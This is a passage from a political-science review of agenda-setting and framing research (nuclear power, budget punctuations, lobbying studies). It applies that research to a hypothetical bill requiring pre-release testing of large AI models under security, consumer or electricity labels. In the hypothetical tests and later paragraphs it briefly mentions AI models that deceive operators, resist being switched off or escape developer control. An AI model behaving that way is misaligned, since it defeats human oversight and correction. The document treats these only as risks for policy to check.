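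The image of nuclear power that supported this system was very favourable. In 1955 Americans heard that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and its promoters also promised jobs, cleaner air and less need for foreign oil. An opponent of one planned plant had little chance inside this system. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* described "a self-serving network of cooperation" that linked the Commission and the Joint Committee to utilities, fuel suppliers and large financial institutions. This is a critic's description, but it fits the formal rules fairly well, since a citizen who disagreed with the Joint Committee had no other committee to ask for a different law.

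Some of the most damaging criticism came from the Commission's own scientists. From 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of its Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued in books, articles and licensing hearings that the radioactivity released by reactors in normal operation increased the risk of cancer and genetic damage. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) recounts that the Commission retreated in 1971 and proposed stricter limits. The dispute continued because other opponents had different complaints. Environmentalists, for instance, objected to the hot water that power stations discharged into lakes and rivers. A nuclear plant needed about 50% more cooling water than a coal or oil plant of the same capacity.

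Baumgartner and Jones followed the change by coding decades of articles in *The New York Times* and in *The Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, and by using records of congressional hearings, regulatory data and stock prices. The pattern for nuclear power was as follows:

| | During the monopoly | From the late 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Fell once experts took over the details | Rose among the press and the public |
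| Tone of coverage | Mostly positive | Negative articles began to outnumber positive ones by the 1970s |
| Venues | The Commission, the Joint Committee and a few other committees | More congressional committees, the courts, states and local governments |

The venues affected one another. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, after environmental groups that had lost in federal agencies appealed to previously uninvolved members. Courts then applied the Act to licences that the Commission had already granted. Some states and towns used planning law to delay construction. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and the Joint Committee in 1977. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of change "subsystem collapse". The 1991 article quoted in *Subsystem collapse* defines it as a reorganisation that lets interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" intrude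 on policy in critical ways.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 fixed the new image of nuclear power in the public's mind. But Cairney reported in 2011 that nobody had commissioned a new American plant since 1977, so the accident cannot have started the decline. (Two new reactors in Georgia have entered service since then.) Utilities also had commercial reasons to stop ordering reactors, because construction costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The case is good evidence that image and venue changed together, but weaker evidence of how much of the industry's decline those changes caused.

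Officials may also have changed their conduct more than their opinions. By the early 1980s, hearings on nuclear power had become more frequent and more critical as public opinion worsened. But Lichter, in *Nuclear power decision makers speak*, warned against assuming that the decision-makers had become as wary as the public. An official who still trusts reactors may regulate them strictly if enough opponents are watching.

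Opponents of nuclear power wanted to stop or slow a programme, and almost any court, committee or planning board could help them do that. Supporters of a new safety measure, such as government testing of AI models, need the new venue to adopt a particular scheme, fund it and keep it running. A venue that is generally sympathetic but prefers some other remedy would be enough for the opponents of nuclear power, but not for the supporters of AI testing.

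### Limited attention and friction

The original theory depended heavily on American committees and agencies. Baumgartner and Jones later developed a more general version that starts from the limits of attention. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out that policymakers rarely lack information. Agencies, companies, campaigners and journalists give them more than they can use, much of it biased. A government copes through parallel processing, dividing the work among subsystems where specialists can deal with thousands of subjects at the same time. The president and Congress as a whole can deal with only one or a few prominent subjects at a time, which is called serial processing.

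Individuals also tend to concentrate on one aspect of a policy when they judge it. Suppose a trade agreement increases growth but benefits a government that tortures its opponents. Legislators who care about both growth and torture may vote for the agreement while they are thinking about growth, then vote against a similar one a year later, after a scandal has made them think about torture. A new issue definition can therefore change a decision without changing anyone's values.

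Friction is whatever makes it hard to turn information into a decision. Some of it is mental, since officials have to notice a problem, interpret it and come up with a response. The rest is institutional, such as rules that require a large majority. Friction delays a response until pressure is strong enough to overcome it, and the response then tends to be large.

In an invented example, two towns each have a dangerous crossing, and each year new evidence justifies spending an extra $0, $1,000 or $2,000 on it. One council spends that amount every year. The other does nothing until the unmet need reaches $10,000, because a smaller need doesn't displace other business, and then it deals with the whole backlog at once.

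| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New need ($000) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Increase by prompt council | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Backlog in slow council's town | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Increase by slow council | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The evidence in year 10 is no stronger than the evidence in years 4 and 7, which the slow council ignored. A newspaper that looked only at year 10 would probably give that year's events too much credit.

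Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare, extreme values. It is calculated by dividing each number's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, raising the result to the fourth power, and averaging the results. The fourth power makes extreme values count for far more than moderate ones. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Both councils increase spending by an average of $1,000 a year. The prompt council's increases have a standard deviation of about $770 and a kurtosis of about 1.7. The slow council's increases have a standard deviation of $3,000 and a kurtosis of 8.1, nearly all of which comes from year 10.

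Statisticians call a distribution leptokurtic if its kurtosis is above 3. Compared with a bell curve, such a distribution typically has a taller, thinner peak, fatter tails, and fewer moderate values. If governments behave like the slow council, their annual budget changes should be leptokurtic.

### The distribution of budget changes

Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the annual percentage change in inflation-adjusted federal budget authority, the amount that Congress permits agencies to commit, for 60 categories of spending from 1947 to 2003. The distribution has a very tall peak, fat tails and fewer moderate changes than a bell curve. Cairney reports that the most common change in the same project's data was a real increase of about 4%, and that 75 of the roughly 3,300 values were increases of more than 160%, whereas a bell curve would predict 15 to 20 outliers.

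Other researchers have found the same general shape in the budgets of American states, Texas school districts and several other countries, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark. The pattern therefore does not depend on the American separation of powers, although institutions seem to affect its strength. One study found smaller sudden changes in the budgets of American states with stronger chief executives.

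Different processes can produce a fat-tailed distribution, so its shape alone is not enough to identify the cause. A mixture of stable and volatile programmes would also have a tall peak and fat tails, even if the changes in each programme followed a bell curve. Small programmes can also triple in size with little public notice. Baumgartner and colleagues mention research by the physicist Albert-László Barabási, who showed that when people do their most urgent tasks first, a few tasks wait an extremely long time. They take this as a sign that their theory describes something general about setting priorities. But it also means that fat tails are weak evidence for one theory of politics over another.

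A comparison of stages of policymaking is more persuasive. If friction causes the lurches, they should be more pronounced where decisions are harder to make. Passing a law is harder than holding a hearing, and researchers found that laws and budgets had distributions further from the bell curve than newspaper coverage, congressional hearings and bill introductions did. Differences in programme size would not obviously explain that.

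None of these figures measures how people understood an issue or which institution dealt with it. The evidence for that part of the theory still comes from case histories of issues such as nuclear power, tobacco and pesticides.

### How groups choose a venue

In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Sarah Pralle (2003) uses the history of campaigns to protect Canadian forests, which became international, to test how groups choose institutions. She supports Baumgartner and Jones's theory in general but finds that venue shopping is less methodical in practice than much writing on it assumes. That writing assumes groups compare the available institutions and pick the one where they are most likely to win.

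She found that groups experiment more and calculate less than most earlier studies had suggested. Groups also choose venues that suit their identity and organisational needs. An association of lawyers, for example, may go to court because its members know litigation and its donors pay for it, even if a legislature would be more receptive. Groups also learn, and some moved to a new venue because they had come to understand the problem differently and the old venue no longer seemed the right place to solve it.

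These findings make it harder to work out why supporters of an AI measure chose a particular label. A group of former defence officials might present a reporting duty as a national security measure because they know the armed services committees, without having considered other committees. Others may adopt the security argument for tactical reasons and gradually come to believe it. Some who first wanted the measure because of catastrophic risk might then stop noticing whether it still addressed that risk.

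It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a group chose well. Pralle later compared the politics of lawn pesticides in Canada and the United States. Canadian campaigners did better, perhaps because Canadian institutions were more receptive, but the order and timing of events also differed between the two countries and could account for some of the difference.

### Explanation and forecasting

Punctuated equilibrium theory is much better at explaining abrupt policy changes than at predicting them, as Baumgartner and colleagues concede. They expect some policy to be changing abruptly almost all the time, but they do not think anybody can foresee when a particular subject will be next or what the outcome will be. A forecaster who assumes that next year will resemble this year will usually be right, but will miss the changes that matter most. Baumgartner and colleagues also admit that the theory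 has become vaguer as they have extended it from policy monopolies to information processing in general.

The theory gives good reason to expect that a new image of an issue will bring in new institutions. It is less useful for predicting which institution will prevail, and it does not predict which policy instrument that institution will choose. It therefore offers only limited help to someone who is deciding how to promote an AI measure and wants to know the outcome. As with Kingdon's streams, studying only successes will always produce the results the theory predicts. A fairer test would also count the times campaigners offered a new image and nothing happened, though these cases leave fewer records.

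### Issues with no subsystem yet

Most of this research concerns subjects that already had a policy monopoly, or at least a settled group of specialists. But Jacobson and colleagues found that American AI policy had neither between 2019 and 2022.

A new issue has no officials whose authority depends on existing policy, so there is less negative feedback to overcome. Its policy image is also unsettled, so a sponsor can choose among several definitions without first discrediting one that everybody accepts. But opponents can use the same definitions, and subsystem shopping means confronting any monopoly in the chosen field. For example, people who present AI as a security matter may escape the technology lobby but come to depend on defence officials.

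Allies are also harder to identify in a new subsystem. In an established one, people have argued for years and know who agrees with them. Karin Ingold, Manuel Fischer and Paul Cairney studied early debates about fracking for gas in Switzerland and Britain. They started from the observation that participants in a new subsystem may not yet know who agrees with them, and may look to people they have worked with on other subjects. If the same applies to AI, the coalition behind a bill may reflect past working relationships as much as agreement about the risk.

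Budget data are of little use for studying new issues, because an annual percentage change cannot be calculated for a programme that had no budget the year before. Case histories are more informative, and they suggest that the first institution to take responsibility for an issue can have a lasting effect. Cairney notes that the costs of nuclear power took about 20 years to become clear to the public, and by then policy was too far advanced to reverse easily. When private companies began building reactors in the 1950s, Congress had the existing Atomic Energy Commission regulate them. The commission kept that role until 1974, even though it also had a stake in promoting reactors.

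## What the theories predict for a risk measure passed under another name

Suppose some legislators fear catastrophic AI risk and draft a bill on testing large models. An independent laboratory must test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power before the developer may release it. The laboratory checks whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon, deceive its operators, or resist attempts to switch it off. A government agency can hold back a model that fails. The sponsors doubt the bill would pass as a measure against catastrophe, so they look for another label.

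The six predictions below describe what might happen to such a bill. They are inferences from agenda-setting theory, and the scholars who developed it were writing about subjects like pesticides, pensions and transport rather than AI. Each prediction comes with an observation that would count against it, because it is easy to fit almost any law to a theory in hindsight.

### Six predictions

1. The policy instrument will come from the stock of the institution that takes the issue. Newcomers to a field may insist on rewriting its rules, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, who add that each venue has "its own language, set of participants, and limitations". An office that issues export licences has forms, inspectors and lawyers for licences, so it would probably turn the testing duty into a licence condition. The prediction fails if the office runs the tests as the sponsors drafted them,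 although it has never run anything similar and had a familiar tool available. Almost any instrument resembles something an agency has done before, so a researcher should list the agency's usual tools before reading the law.

2. The solution that legislators adopt will have existed before the problem became prominent. A policy window may close before anyone can draft something new, and people attached to an instrument keep it ready. Béland and Howlett think this order may well be the norm, though they concede that few studies had tested the idea of instrument constituencies when they wrote. Piross warns that such a group can produce an "oversupply" of its favourite instrument, because experts who concentrate on one tool may pay less attention to alternatives. The prediction would be wrong if officials devised the main provision after the problem became prominent, with no earlier draft, pilot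 scheme or foreign law to copy. A vague resemblance to an old idea should not count in its favour. Better evidence would be a dated document that contains much the same provision.

3. Coverage will shrink to what the label justifies. Legislators tend to concentrate on one aspect of a policy at a time, so they will judge each clause by the bill's stated purpose. If that purpose is to protect children, a developer that sells only to drug companies will ask why the bill covers it. The same label may bring in chatbots that are too weak to cause a catastrophe. A law can therefore regulate more companies than its sponsors planned and still cover less of the risk they care about. A child-protection law that required tests of models no child could use would be evidence against the prediction.

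4. The measure's survival will depend on the politics of its label. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argues that policies last longer when they create large organisations that are costly to set up, benefit sizeable organised groups, or involve commitments around which people plan their lives. Older Americans are well placed to defend Social Security, whereas families on cash assistance could not put up an effective fight against the welfare reform of 1996. Most defenders of a relabelled measure will be people who value its stated purpose, and if they lose interest, few others will fight for it. Their interest may not follow the facts closely. Baumgartner and colleagues cite James True's finding that domestic politics influenced American defence spending more than the dissolution of the Soviet Union did. The prediction is wrong if testing continues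 long after the label has lost its supporters, or if legislators abolish it while the label is still popular.

5. Provisions that serve only catastrophic risk will be the first to go in bargaining. Sponsors who have promoted a bill as consumer protection cannot easily explain why a laboratory must check whether a model would resist attempts to switch it off, and no consumer group will miss the check. Dropping it may win votes at little cost, much like a decision by flight in the garbage can model. However, these provisions may also be the most expensive ones for developers, who would lobby against them under any label. A fair test therefore compares provisions of similar cost. If sponsors give up those that serve the label and keep those that serve only catastrophic risk, the prediction is wrong.

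6. Legislators will do little for a long time and then make a large change whose content is hard to foresee. Like the council that let its dangerous crossing wait ten years, Congress might pass a major AI law after a minor incident, having done nothing about a worse one a year earlier. Small amendments every year, in step with the evidence, would contradict the prediction, and so would a record of forecasters correctly describing major laws in advance. Researchers have to fix the period beforehand, because otherwise any quiet spell can pass for the calm before a large change. The same pattern should appear under any label, so finding it would reveal little about relabelling.

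### The testing bill under three labels

The sponsors could promote their bill as national security, consumer protection or electricity supply. If the predictions hold, the results in the American federal system might look like this:

| | National security | Consumer protection | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely venue | Armed services and foreign affairs committees; Defense and Commerce Departments | Commerce committees; Federal Trade Commission | Energy committees; federal and state electricity regulators |
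| Likely instrument | Secret tests in government laboratories; export licences | Duty to publish test results; penalties for false claims | Conditions for connecting data centres to the grid |
| Likely allies | Defence officials; legislators worried about China | Consumer and parents' groups; trial lawyers | Households worried about their bills; residents near planned data centres |
| Likely omissions | Public results; loss of control without a foreign enemy | Models sold only to businesses; power to stop a release | Any test of the model itself |

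If the bill were presented as a security measure, it would go to people who already deal with weapons and secrets, so the test for help with biological weapons would probably survive. They might prefer to have government staff with security clearances run the tests instead of an independent laboratory. The test for loss of control is harder to fit in, because a model can escape control without an enemy's involvement. Sponsors could call the test protection against sabotage, but officials might then look for foreign interference and overlook a model that misbehaves without it. If the results were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had let a developer release a model that failed.

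The Federal Trade Commission mostly acts against unfair or deceptive practices after they occur. Under the Commission, a requirement to test models before release could easily become a duty to publish results without misstating them. The label also concerns what a company owes its customers, and most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker.

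An electricity regulator has good reason to ask how much power a data centre needs, but not what a model trained there can do. The bill's threshold would probably change from computing power to megawatts, and a developer might stay below it by spreading training over several sites. Limits on grid connections could slow AI development in general, which some of the sponsors might welcome, but they would not lead laboratories to test their models. In the House of Representatives, the consumer and electricity versions could both go to the Energy and Commerce Committee, so the difference between them would come more from the policy subsystem than from the venue.

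The security label therefore seems likely to preserve more of the original tests, and the consumer label more of the publicity. Sponsors who wanted both could combine the labels, but they would have to bargain with two sets of committees and allies.

### A modest law as a first step

Someone who accepts all six predictions can still favour relabelling, because even a narrow law gives an agency staff, equipment and legal authority, which later governments can extend.

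Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has made a similar case in response to declining political interest in AI safety. At the Paris summit in early 2025, for example, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about it. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends proposals that reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve another goal, and she rejects advancing safety policies under false pretences. One of her examples is building a government's ability to monitor AI, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. This work can also help a government interested in innovation to spot new applications, and one concerned with security to understand foreign threats. She also wants people to draft rules that are politically impossible today, so that they are ready if interest returns. However, she only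 argues for the strategy in the essay and does not follow any measure to see whether it grew.

Research on gradual change offers some evidence. A Liberal government reduced the powers of Britain's House of Lords in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one later removed most of the hereditary peers. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, consider the combined effect a fundamental transformation, in which an undemocratic bastion of traditional interests became a defender of civil liberties. They and Hacker both describe three ways in which a policy can change while the old rules stay on the books:

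- Layering means adding new rules alongside the old ones. Congress could require a test for help with weapons and add a test for loss of control five years later.
- Conversion means applying an existing rule to a new purpose. Officials might decide that "threat to national security" in a testing law includes a model that escapes its developer's control.
- Drift means that a rule's effect changes because circumstances change and nobody updates it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of them.

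The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the best example supporting the first-step view. Congress nearly rejected the provision that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and passed only a very weak version. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, who take the case from Robert Lieberman, write that this turned a weak rule into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

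But the 1964 law, though weak, had not been relabelled. It was openly meant to prevent discrimination, and the groups that pressed for stronger enforcement wanted the same thing. People who fear losing control of AI would find it much harder to persuade a judge that Congress had passed a consumer fraud law to prevent that.

Social Security comes closer to relabelling. Mahoney and Thelen report Alan Jacobs's argument that Franklin Roosevelt chose contributory financing to stop populists from expanding the programme recklessly. Years later, the same arrangement protected it from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Béland and Howlett say Roosevelt intended that protection, but Jacobs regards it as unanticipated. If Jacobs is right, a provision can later serve a purpose that nobody intended when adopting it, which is encouraging but hard to plan for.

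Hacker gives a less encouraging example. In 1974 Congress passed ERISA, an employee benefits law that dealt mainly with pensions. One clause, which hardly anybody noticed at the time, exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and after that they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause to keep the exemption. The clause increasingly frustrated states' efforts to reduce the number of people without health insurance.

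An AI law could have a similar effect if its sponsors accepted a clause overriding state laws in return for a narrow federal test. The next law would then be harder to pass, because states could not add what the federal law had left out and developers would only have to block amendments in Congress.

If a modest law works as a first step, its agency should start studying loss of control even where the law doesn't require it, later laws should give the agency new duties, and legislators should update the threshold as technology changes. If the label determines what the measure does, the agency will keep to the stated purpose and the threshold will go out of date. Opponents of a second bill may also argue that the first has already dealt with AI.

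Later strengthening does not prove the first-step view, because legislators might have passed the stronger law anyway. A better test would compare states that passed a modest law with similar states that did not, and see which adopted stronger rules sooner. The comparison also needs a deadline. Mahoney and Thelen point out that gradual change often becomes visible only over a longer period than researchers usually study, so without one, a supporter of first steps can always reply that the second step is still to come.

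### Disagreements and gaps

Hacker and Mahoney and Thelen use much the same vocabulary, but they disagree about when each kind of change happens. Both ask whether opponents can easily block change and how much discretion officials have in applying the existing policy. Hacker also considers how strong the policy's supporters are. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their scheme from Hacker's work, yet the two schemes give different answers in every combination:

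| Can opponents easily block change? | Officials' discretion | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Drift | Layering |
| Yes | High | Conversion | Drift |
| No | Low | Layering | Displacement (new rules replace old ones) |
| No | High | Formal revision or repeal | Conversion |

Opponents can often block a bill in the US Congress. Suppose a US testing law gave officials a lot of discretion. Hacker would expect people who could not amend the law to reinterpret it. Mahoney and Thelen would expect drift, because they assume that strong opponents can block a new interpretation as well as a new law. The first-step strategy looks much better if Hacker is right. The history of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission seems to support him, although Mahoney and Thelen could answer that opponents in Congress had no veto over the courts.

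The theories also differ over where an instrument comes from. If an outside group has a complete draft of an instrument that the responsible agency has never used, Kingdon's account suggests that the draft will be adopted because it is ready. Research on venues suggests that the agency will prefer its own tools. Neither explains whether the draft's readiness or the agency's preference has more influence.

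The theories also disagree about what counts as change. Mahoney and Thelen criticise theories that explain institutional change mainly by outside shocks, and expect much of it to happen through the way rules are interpreted and enforced. A study that looked only at budgets and new laws could find little change over ten years while officials were converting a testing programme to another purpose. Baumgartner and colleagues do not explain change only by outside shocks, but their budget data might not show such a conversion.

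None of these theories predicts whether a law will reduce catastrophic risk, which depends partly on how good the tests are. They also cannot establish whether the sponsors' bill would have passed if it had been presented as a risk measure.

The predictions also overlap. If a testing law results in no effective check for loss of control, the cause could be the label, the bargaining or the agency, and only the law's history can help tell them apart. If the sponsors left the check out of their first draft, they were probably fitting the bill to its label. If it disappeared in committee, bargaining is the more likely explanation. If Congress required the check but the agency never carried it out, the agency may have kept to the work it already knew.

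## Evidence from lobbying records and policy documents

All six predictions assume that a bill's sponsors can choose its label. In American politics, opponents of abortion famously did this when they gave the name "partial-birth abortion" to a procedure that doctors call intact dilation and extraction. Defenders of abortion rights never got a neutral term back into general use. The political scientist William Riker collected a dozen similar stories. In one, Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. He could not win by arguing that the gas was dangerous, because most senators were relieved that it was going to another state. He argued instead that President Nixon had ignored a resolution requiring him to consult the Senate, and won enough votes to ban the shipment.

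But Riker chose cases in which the tactic worked, so his book cannot show how often it works. James Druckman, who studies framing, has said that scholars who look for a framing effect nearly always find one.

### How often frames change

In *Washington* (2007), Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling issues at random. They picked organisations from the reports that lobbyists file with Congress, giving those that listed more issues a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each about the latest issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the definitions of "boat" and "ship" in workers' compensation. They then interviewed other leading participants, including opponents and officials, bringing the total to 315 interviews. After 18 to 24 months they telephoned one person per issue, repeated the main argument that person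 had given, and asked whether it was still in use and whether anyone had introduced new ones. They also checked press coverage.

The researchers called a reframing complete if a new frame came to dominate the debate, and partial if it changed the debate without dominating it. They found one complete and three partial reframings among the 98 issues (4%), and concluded that reframing is "exceedingly rare". Excluding 13 issues that had already been settled raises the figure only to 5%.

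In one partial reframing, the Bush administration disliked a ban on new roads in national forests and introduced the argument that local officials should decide. In another, a bankruptcy bill became partly a dispute over whether anti-abortion groups should have to pay claims from clinic protests. In the third, shopkeepers argued that untaxed internet sales were unfair to them. The complete reframing concerned a telephone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. Phone companies wanted Congress to abolish it, but the economy weakened and legislators began to see the tax as $5 billion a year in revenue that they could not spare. That change, which no lobbyist brought about, defeated the proposal.

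Policy changed on 30% of the issues within two years and on 40% within four, so most of the changes happened under the old frame. People who want a measure against catastrophic AI risk may therefore not need a new label to make progress. If they think they have the time, being patient may be enough.

Berry and colleagues say reframing is rare because of resources, political realities and beliefs. Under resources, they point out that opponents fight back. Environmental groups and car makers watched each other so closely on fuel economy that their lobbyists could describe the opposing arguments in great detail. Advocates also put work into a particular argument. Lockheed Martin's Washington office constantly gathers evidence that its C-130 transport plane performs well for its cost, and much of that evidence would be useless for a different argument. Coalition members may also have to renegotiate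 their common message before any of them can change it.

A lobby that faces a hostile majority often does better by waiting for an election than by inventing an argument its opponents will see through. Supporters of hearing tests for newborns made the same case for about ten years before Congress put a programme into a larger bill. Journalists also distrust new frames, and on many issues the harder task is getting any coverage at all.

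Many lobbyists, especially those who work for unions and citizen groups, sincerely believe their main argument and will not drop it. All lobbyists also depend on their reputations. A congressional aide who has persuaded a legislator to adopt one argument will not welcome a different one from the same lobbyist six months later. Switching arguments is especially hard for people who have publicly demanded AI safety tests to prevent a catastrophe. If they present the same tests as child protection a year later, anyone who remembers the original argument may trust them less.

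A shock can loosen these constraints for a while. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington lobbyists rushed to present their proposals as national security measures. A trade association of road-sign makers asked for more federal money for street signs, arguing that Americans would need them to avoid traffic jams after an attack. Some groups got older proposals into security legislation.

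Berry and colleagues did not count attempts at reframing, so the 4% figure is not a success rate, and they could not tell whether advocates had tried and failed or had seldom tried. They also treated a change of emphasis as ordinary strategy rather than reframing, as when an environmental group stresses market-based arguments while conservatives are in power. Promoting an AI measure under another label may be only a change of emphasis, so it could be common even if reframing as they define it is rare. The follow-up period was also short, and Berry and colleagues note that the American death penalty debate took many years to centre on wrongful convictions.

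### Individual and collective framing

In *The Two Faces of Framing*, Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007) distinguish individual framing, a lobbyist's choice of argument, from collective issue definition, the way everybody involved understands the issue. Their example is the Bolkestein Directive, a European Union proposal to open national markets in services. The proposal had many aspects, but public debate came to focus on "Polish plumbers" who would take jobs in richer member states. Baumgartner and Mahoney doubt that lobbyists' efforts alone could explain why this aspect displaced all the others.

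Christine Mahoney interviewed 82 lobbyists active in the EU, and 28 of them (34%) said they used different arguments for different targets. One represented technology companies that a proposed law would have required to store communications data. He spoke frankly about the industry with telecoms officials, who cared about its jobs and revenue, but he claimed to be helpless when he spoke to justice officials, telling them that even the experts had no idea how to store the data. A chemicals lobbyist told the Greens that testing salt would take effort away from more dangerous substances, and told the left about the industry's two million jobs.

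The other 54 used the same arguments with everyone. Some dealt with only one institution, and others were afraid of looking manipulative. One lobbyist did stress different points to different departments of the European Commission, but even he sent each a copy of what he had sent the other, to avoid suspicion.

Advocates can decide what they say, but they have much less control over what everyone else discusses. Baumgartner and Mahoney suggest that people take up an aspect of an issue partly because they see others doing so, which keeps most definitions stable but occasionally lets one spread very fast. When the collective definition of an issue changes, the effects can be large. Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun studied about 4,000 newspaper articles on the American death penalty from 1960 to 2005. They linked the rise of the wrongful-conviction frame to the number of death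 sentences each year, after controlling for public opinion and crime rates.

Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, compared the effects of an organisation's own framing with those of its allies' collective framing. They used newspaper articles on 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain to record the arguments of more than 600 organisations, such as companies, trade unions and campaign groups. They grouped organisations that took the same position on an issue into a "camp". An organisation's own frame had no significant effect on whether it got the outcome it wanted, but its camp's frame did. The predicted probability of success rose from 26% in the least united camps to 65% in the most united ones. The probability was 63% when the camp's frame came to dominate the debate and 41% when a different frame did.

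These differences are large, but the first compares the two extremes in the data. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because organisations may unite behind an argument after seeing that it is winning. Newspapers also leave out what lobbyists say in private, which is where Mahoney's interviewees tailored their arguments.

If unity does help, it gives supporters of an AI testing bill a reason to settle on the most widely shared argument. Suppose that ten groups support the bill, eight to protect consumers and two because they fear catastrophe. The two would improve the bill's chances by talking about consumers. The bill could become a relabelled measure in this way without anyone planning it. Junk and Rasmussen count an organisation as successful if it gets the policy it publicly supported, so they would count the two groups as successful even if the law did nothing about catastrophe.

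### Whether the results apply to AI

Berry and colleagues stress that they studied reframing, not initial framing. Most of their lobbyists were working on bills already well advanced or on problems that went back years. Jacobson and colleagues found in their work on state legislatures that AI policy had no settled coalitions between 2019 and 2022, so most of the obstacles that Berry and colleagues describe were weak. Few advocates had spent years building evidence for one argument, and few opponents were watching for a new one. The rarity of reframing in Washington around 2000 is therefore weak evidence of how easily a sponsor could choose the first label for an AI bill in 2021.

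The 98-issue study is probably more relevant to the present, because by 2026 developers, child-safety groups and defence officials had spent years arguing about AI, and Congress and many states had repeatedly debated bills. If AI now behaves like an ordinary issue, the labels that sponsors chose in the early 2020s will be hard to change, even for people who find that a label has sent their measure in the wrong direction. However, no study has repeated the 98-issue design for AI, and the sponsor of a wholly new kind of proposal may still be free to choose its label.

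### Ethics in federal AI documents

The best evidence on how the American government first defined AI comes from Schiff's analysis of 63 strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. He went through about 2,300 pages paragraph by paragraph and marked every mention of an issue frame, a problem, a solution, or an event or statistic given as a reason to act. He classified most of these as either "traditional", such as economic growth and military strength, or "transformative", such as fairness and human rights. To keep long documents from dominating the results, he also calculated each item's share of the mentions in its document.

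A reader who only checked whether ethics appeared would think it had done very well:

| Issue frame | Documents that mention it | Documents in which it is the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

In the other seven documents, no single frame came first. Schiff concluded that officials had added ethics to ordinary innovation policy, often in introductions and mission statements. Just over half of the solutions he identified were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers. The most common problem was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits.

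Schiff's "hybrid" category covers subjects such as trust, transparency, privacy and safety. People usually think of these as ethical concerns, but officials often justified them as ways to get AI adopted. The Department of Commerce, for example, wanted explainable AI systems partly because suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The Department of Homeland Security wanted public trust partly to protect its own reputation.

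This is the closest thing in the documents to relabelling, and it shows how a new reason for acting can change which response would be sufficient. A government worried that a biased system might harm people needs to find and correct the bias, but if it is worried that suspicion will slow adoption, a reassuring information campaign might do just as well. Schiff also sees a more hopeful possibility, that turning an abstract aim into routine engineering practice may be a necessary step towards acting on it, and that hybrid solutions such as impact assessments and technical standards could serve ethical purposes if people design them to.

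Schiff suggests that agencies faced institutional limits, which bears on the first prediction, that an institution will use its familiar tools. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could easily deal with the safety of self-driving cars, but its usual work had not equipped it to address inequality. Schiff considers the support for this explanation tentative.

Catastrophic risk hardly appeared in the documents. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, was among the problems excluded from the analysis because each came up fewer than 63 times in all, or less than once per document on average. Warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either. The documents therefore offer no example of officials taking up a catastrophic-risk measure under another name. They show what happened to a different concern that was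 far more popular with officials.

Schiff did all the marking himself, and the line between "hybrid" and "transformative" is a matter of judgement, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed with him. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch. They cannot show what legislators thought or what officials discussed in private before publishing them.

### Who followed whom

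Counting documents cannot show whether officials were responding to anyone. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for such responses in three sets of data from 2017 to 2019: about 4.9 million posts on Twitter (now X) that used the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify three frames (innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries), then added up the posts and articles for each week.

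His first method compared two groups within the same week, after allowing for trends and for the tendency of one week to resemble the next. The table shows how much members of Congress posted, relative to their weekly average, when the public's posts rose by one standard deviation:

| Posts counted | Change in congressional posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | +22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20% | 0.015 |
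| Ethics | +13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. In the other direction, an equal rise in congressional posts was associated with a rise of only 2% in posts by the public.

Posts in the same week do not reveal who moved first, so Schiff also used vector autoregression. This method predicts each group's activity from the recent past of all the groups at once. He used the two previous weeks, which gives an equation like this for Congress:

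*Congress this week = constant + a₁ × Congress last week + a₂ × Congress two weeks ago + b₁ × public last week + b₂ × public two weeks ago + c₁ × newspaper last week + c₂ × newspaper two weeks ago + error*

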